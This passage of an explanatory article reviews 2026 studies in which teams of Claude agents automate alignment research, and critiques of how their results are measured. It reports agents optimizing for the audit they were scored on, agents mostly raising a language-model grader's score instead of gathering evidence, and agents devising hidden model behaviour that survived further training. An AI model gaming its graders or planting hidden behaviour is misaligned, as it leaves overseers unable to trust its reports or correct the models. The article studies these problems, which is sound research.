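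A more basic limitation is that the agents used scores based on correct answers to see whether each idea worked. People supervising a superhuman model would lack those answers, so they would have to choose a method developed elsewhere and trust it to transfer. One of the two methods tested did not transfer to coding, and the researchers could tell only because they had the correct answers for that task too.

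### Benchmarks in place of a supervisor

In August 2026, Chen and colleagues gave teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents a different kind of problem, finding ways to train alignment failures out of small open models. The researchers chose ten failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users even when they are wrong) and compliance with jailbreaks, all of which already had public benchmarks. Every method had to work within about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor, without copying the behaviour of a stronger model.

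The score resembles PGR but involves no weak supervisor. A score of 0 is the model before training, and 1 is a perfect result on the benchmark. The agents' methods reduced all ten failures, and the improvements carried over to benchmarks the agents had not seen and to models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic's *automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, while human researchers closed 20%.

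The human figures come from 28 researchers with experience in AI safety, who had up to eight hours to propose a method. The agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven failures for which the researchers made proposals, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. When they gave agents a human idea to start from, the agents did no better, whereas different starting points had helped considerably in the April study.

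A smaller experiment came closer to the original problem, because a weaker model did the work of aligning a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, the best result, which used only about 2,400 training examples, scored 65% on an automated audit of all ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model. However, Sonnet 5 had been optimizing for that audit. The two models were also only two points apart (156 and 158) on the researchers' general capability index, whereas OpenAI's experiments covered far wider gaps.

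### Who decides what to measure

Both studies gave the agents a score to improve. A score suits agents because they can try hundreds of ideas and drop the bad ones within hours, without waiting for a person's opinion. Anthropic chose the weak-to-strong problem partly for this reason, and acknowledged that most alignment problems are not as neat. Wen and colleagues expect that the hard part of alignment research will now be designing good measures rather than thinking of methods.

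In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute doubt that agents' success on measurable tasks is much evidence of how they will do on other tasks. They distinguish "crisp" tasks, where experts can agree on whether an answer is right, from "fuzzy" ones, where they may not. Devising PGR required fuzzy judgment, and people did that part. The agents only optimized it. If agents later devise the measures too, any flaw that reviewers miss in a measure will affect all the research that relies on it.

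Deciding whether a new model is safe is also a fuzzy task, because it means weighing many findings. Ten papers might each suggest that the model is not scheming. If copies of one agent wrote all ten and made the same mistaken assumption, the ten papers would provide little more evidence than one. Bowkis and colleagues think this could mislead people badly even if no agent intends to deceive.

Anthropic hopes that better weak-to-strong methods would themselves help, by letting people train agents to judge fuzzy work. But someone would have to check whether the training had succeeded, and Bowkis and colleagues point out that nobody can measure this directly on tasks that people judge unreliably. The April study avoided this problem by using tasks with known answers.

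*Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, by researchers at Arcadia Impact, describes teams of four to six Claude agents working on other alignment tasks. In the most successful run, the score reached its maximum almost at once. The agents could not raise it further, so they made up harder tests of their own and found a way to give a model hidden behaviour that survived further training. In another run, agents had to collect evidence for a blog post that a language model graded, and they mostly worked on raising the grade.

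The Arcadia researchers also found that agents' descriptions of their work became harder to understand as a run went on. Wen and colleagues, however, could still follow their agents' ideas, and checking those ideas took them far less time than coming up with them would have. They expect this to change if developers train agents only for results.

In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether agents can decide what to measure. At Meta, they had an agent build benchmarks for AI research, which other models then tried to solve. A benchmark the agent designed without human direction was far too easy, and Claude Opus 5 scored 98.0 out of 100 on it. On a benchmark about judging authors' replies to peer reviewers, the model scored 83.1 when the agent had a one-sentence instruction from a person, and 65.9 when it had a detailed specification with selected sources.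 The unaided result comes from a single run on a subject the agent chose, so the subject may explain part of the difference. Li and colleagues expect agents to need less of this help as models improve.
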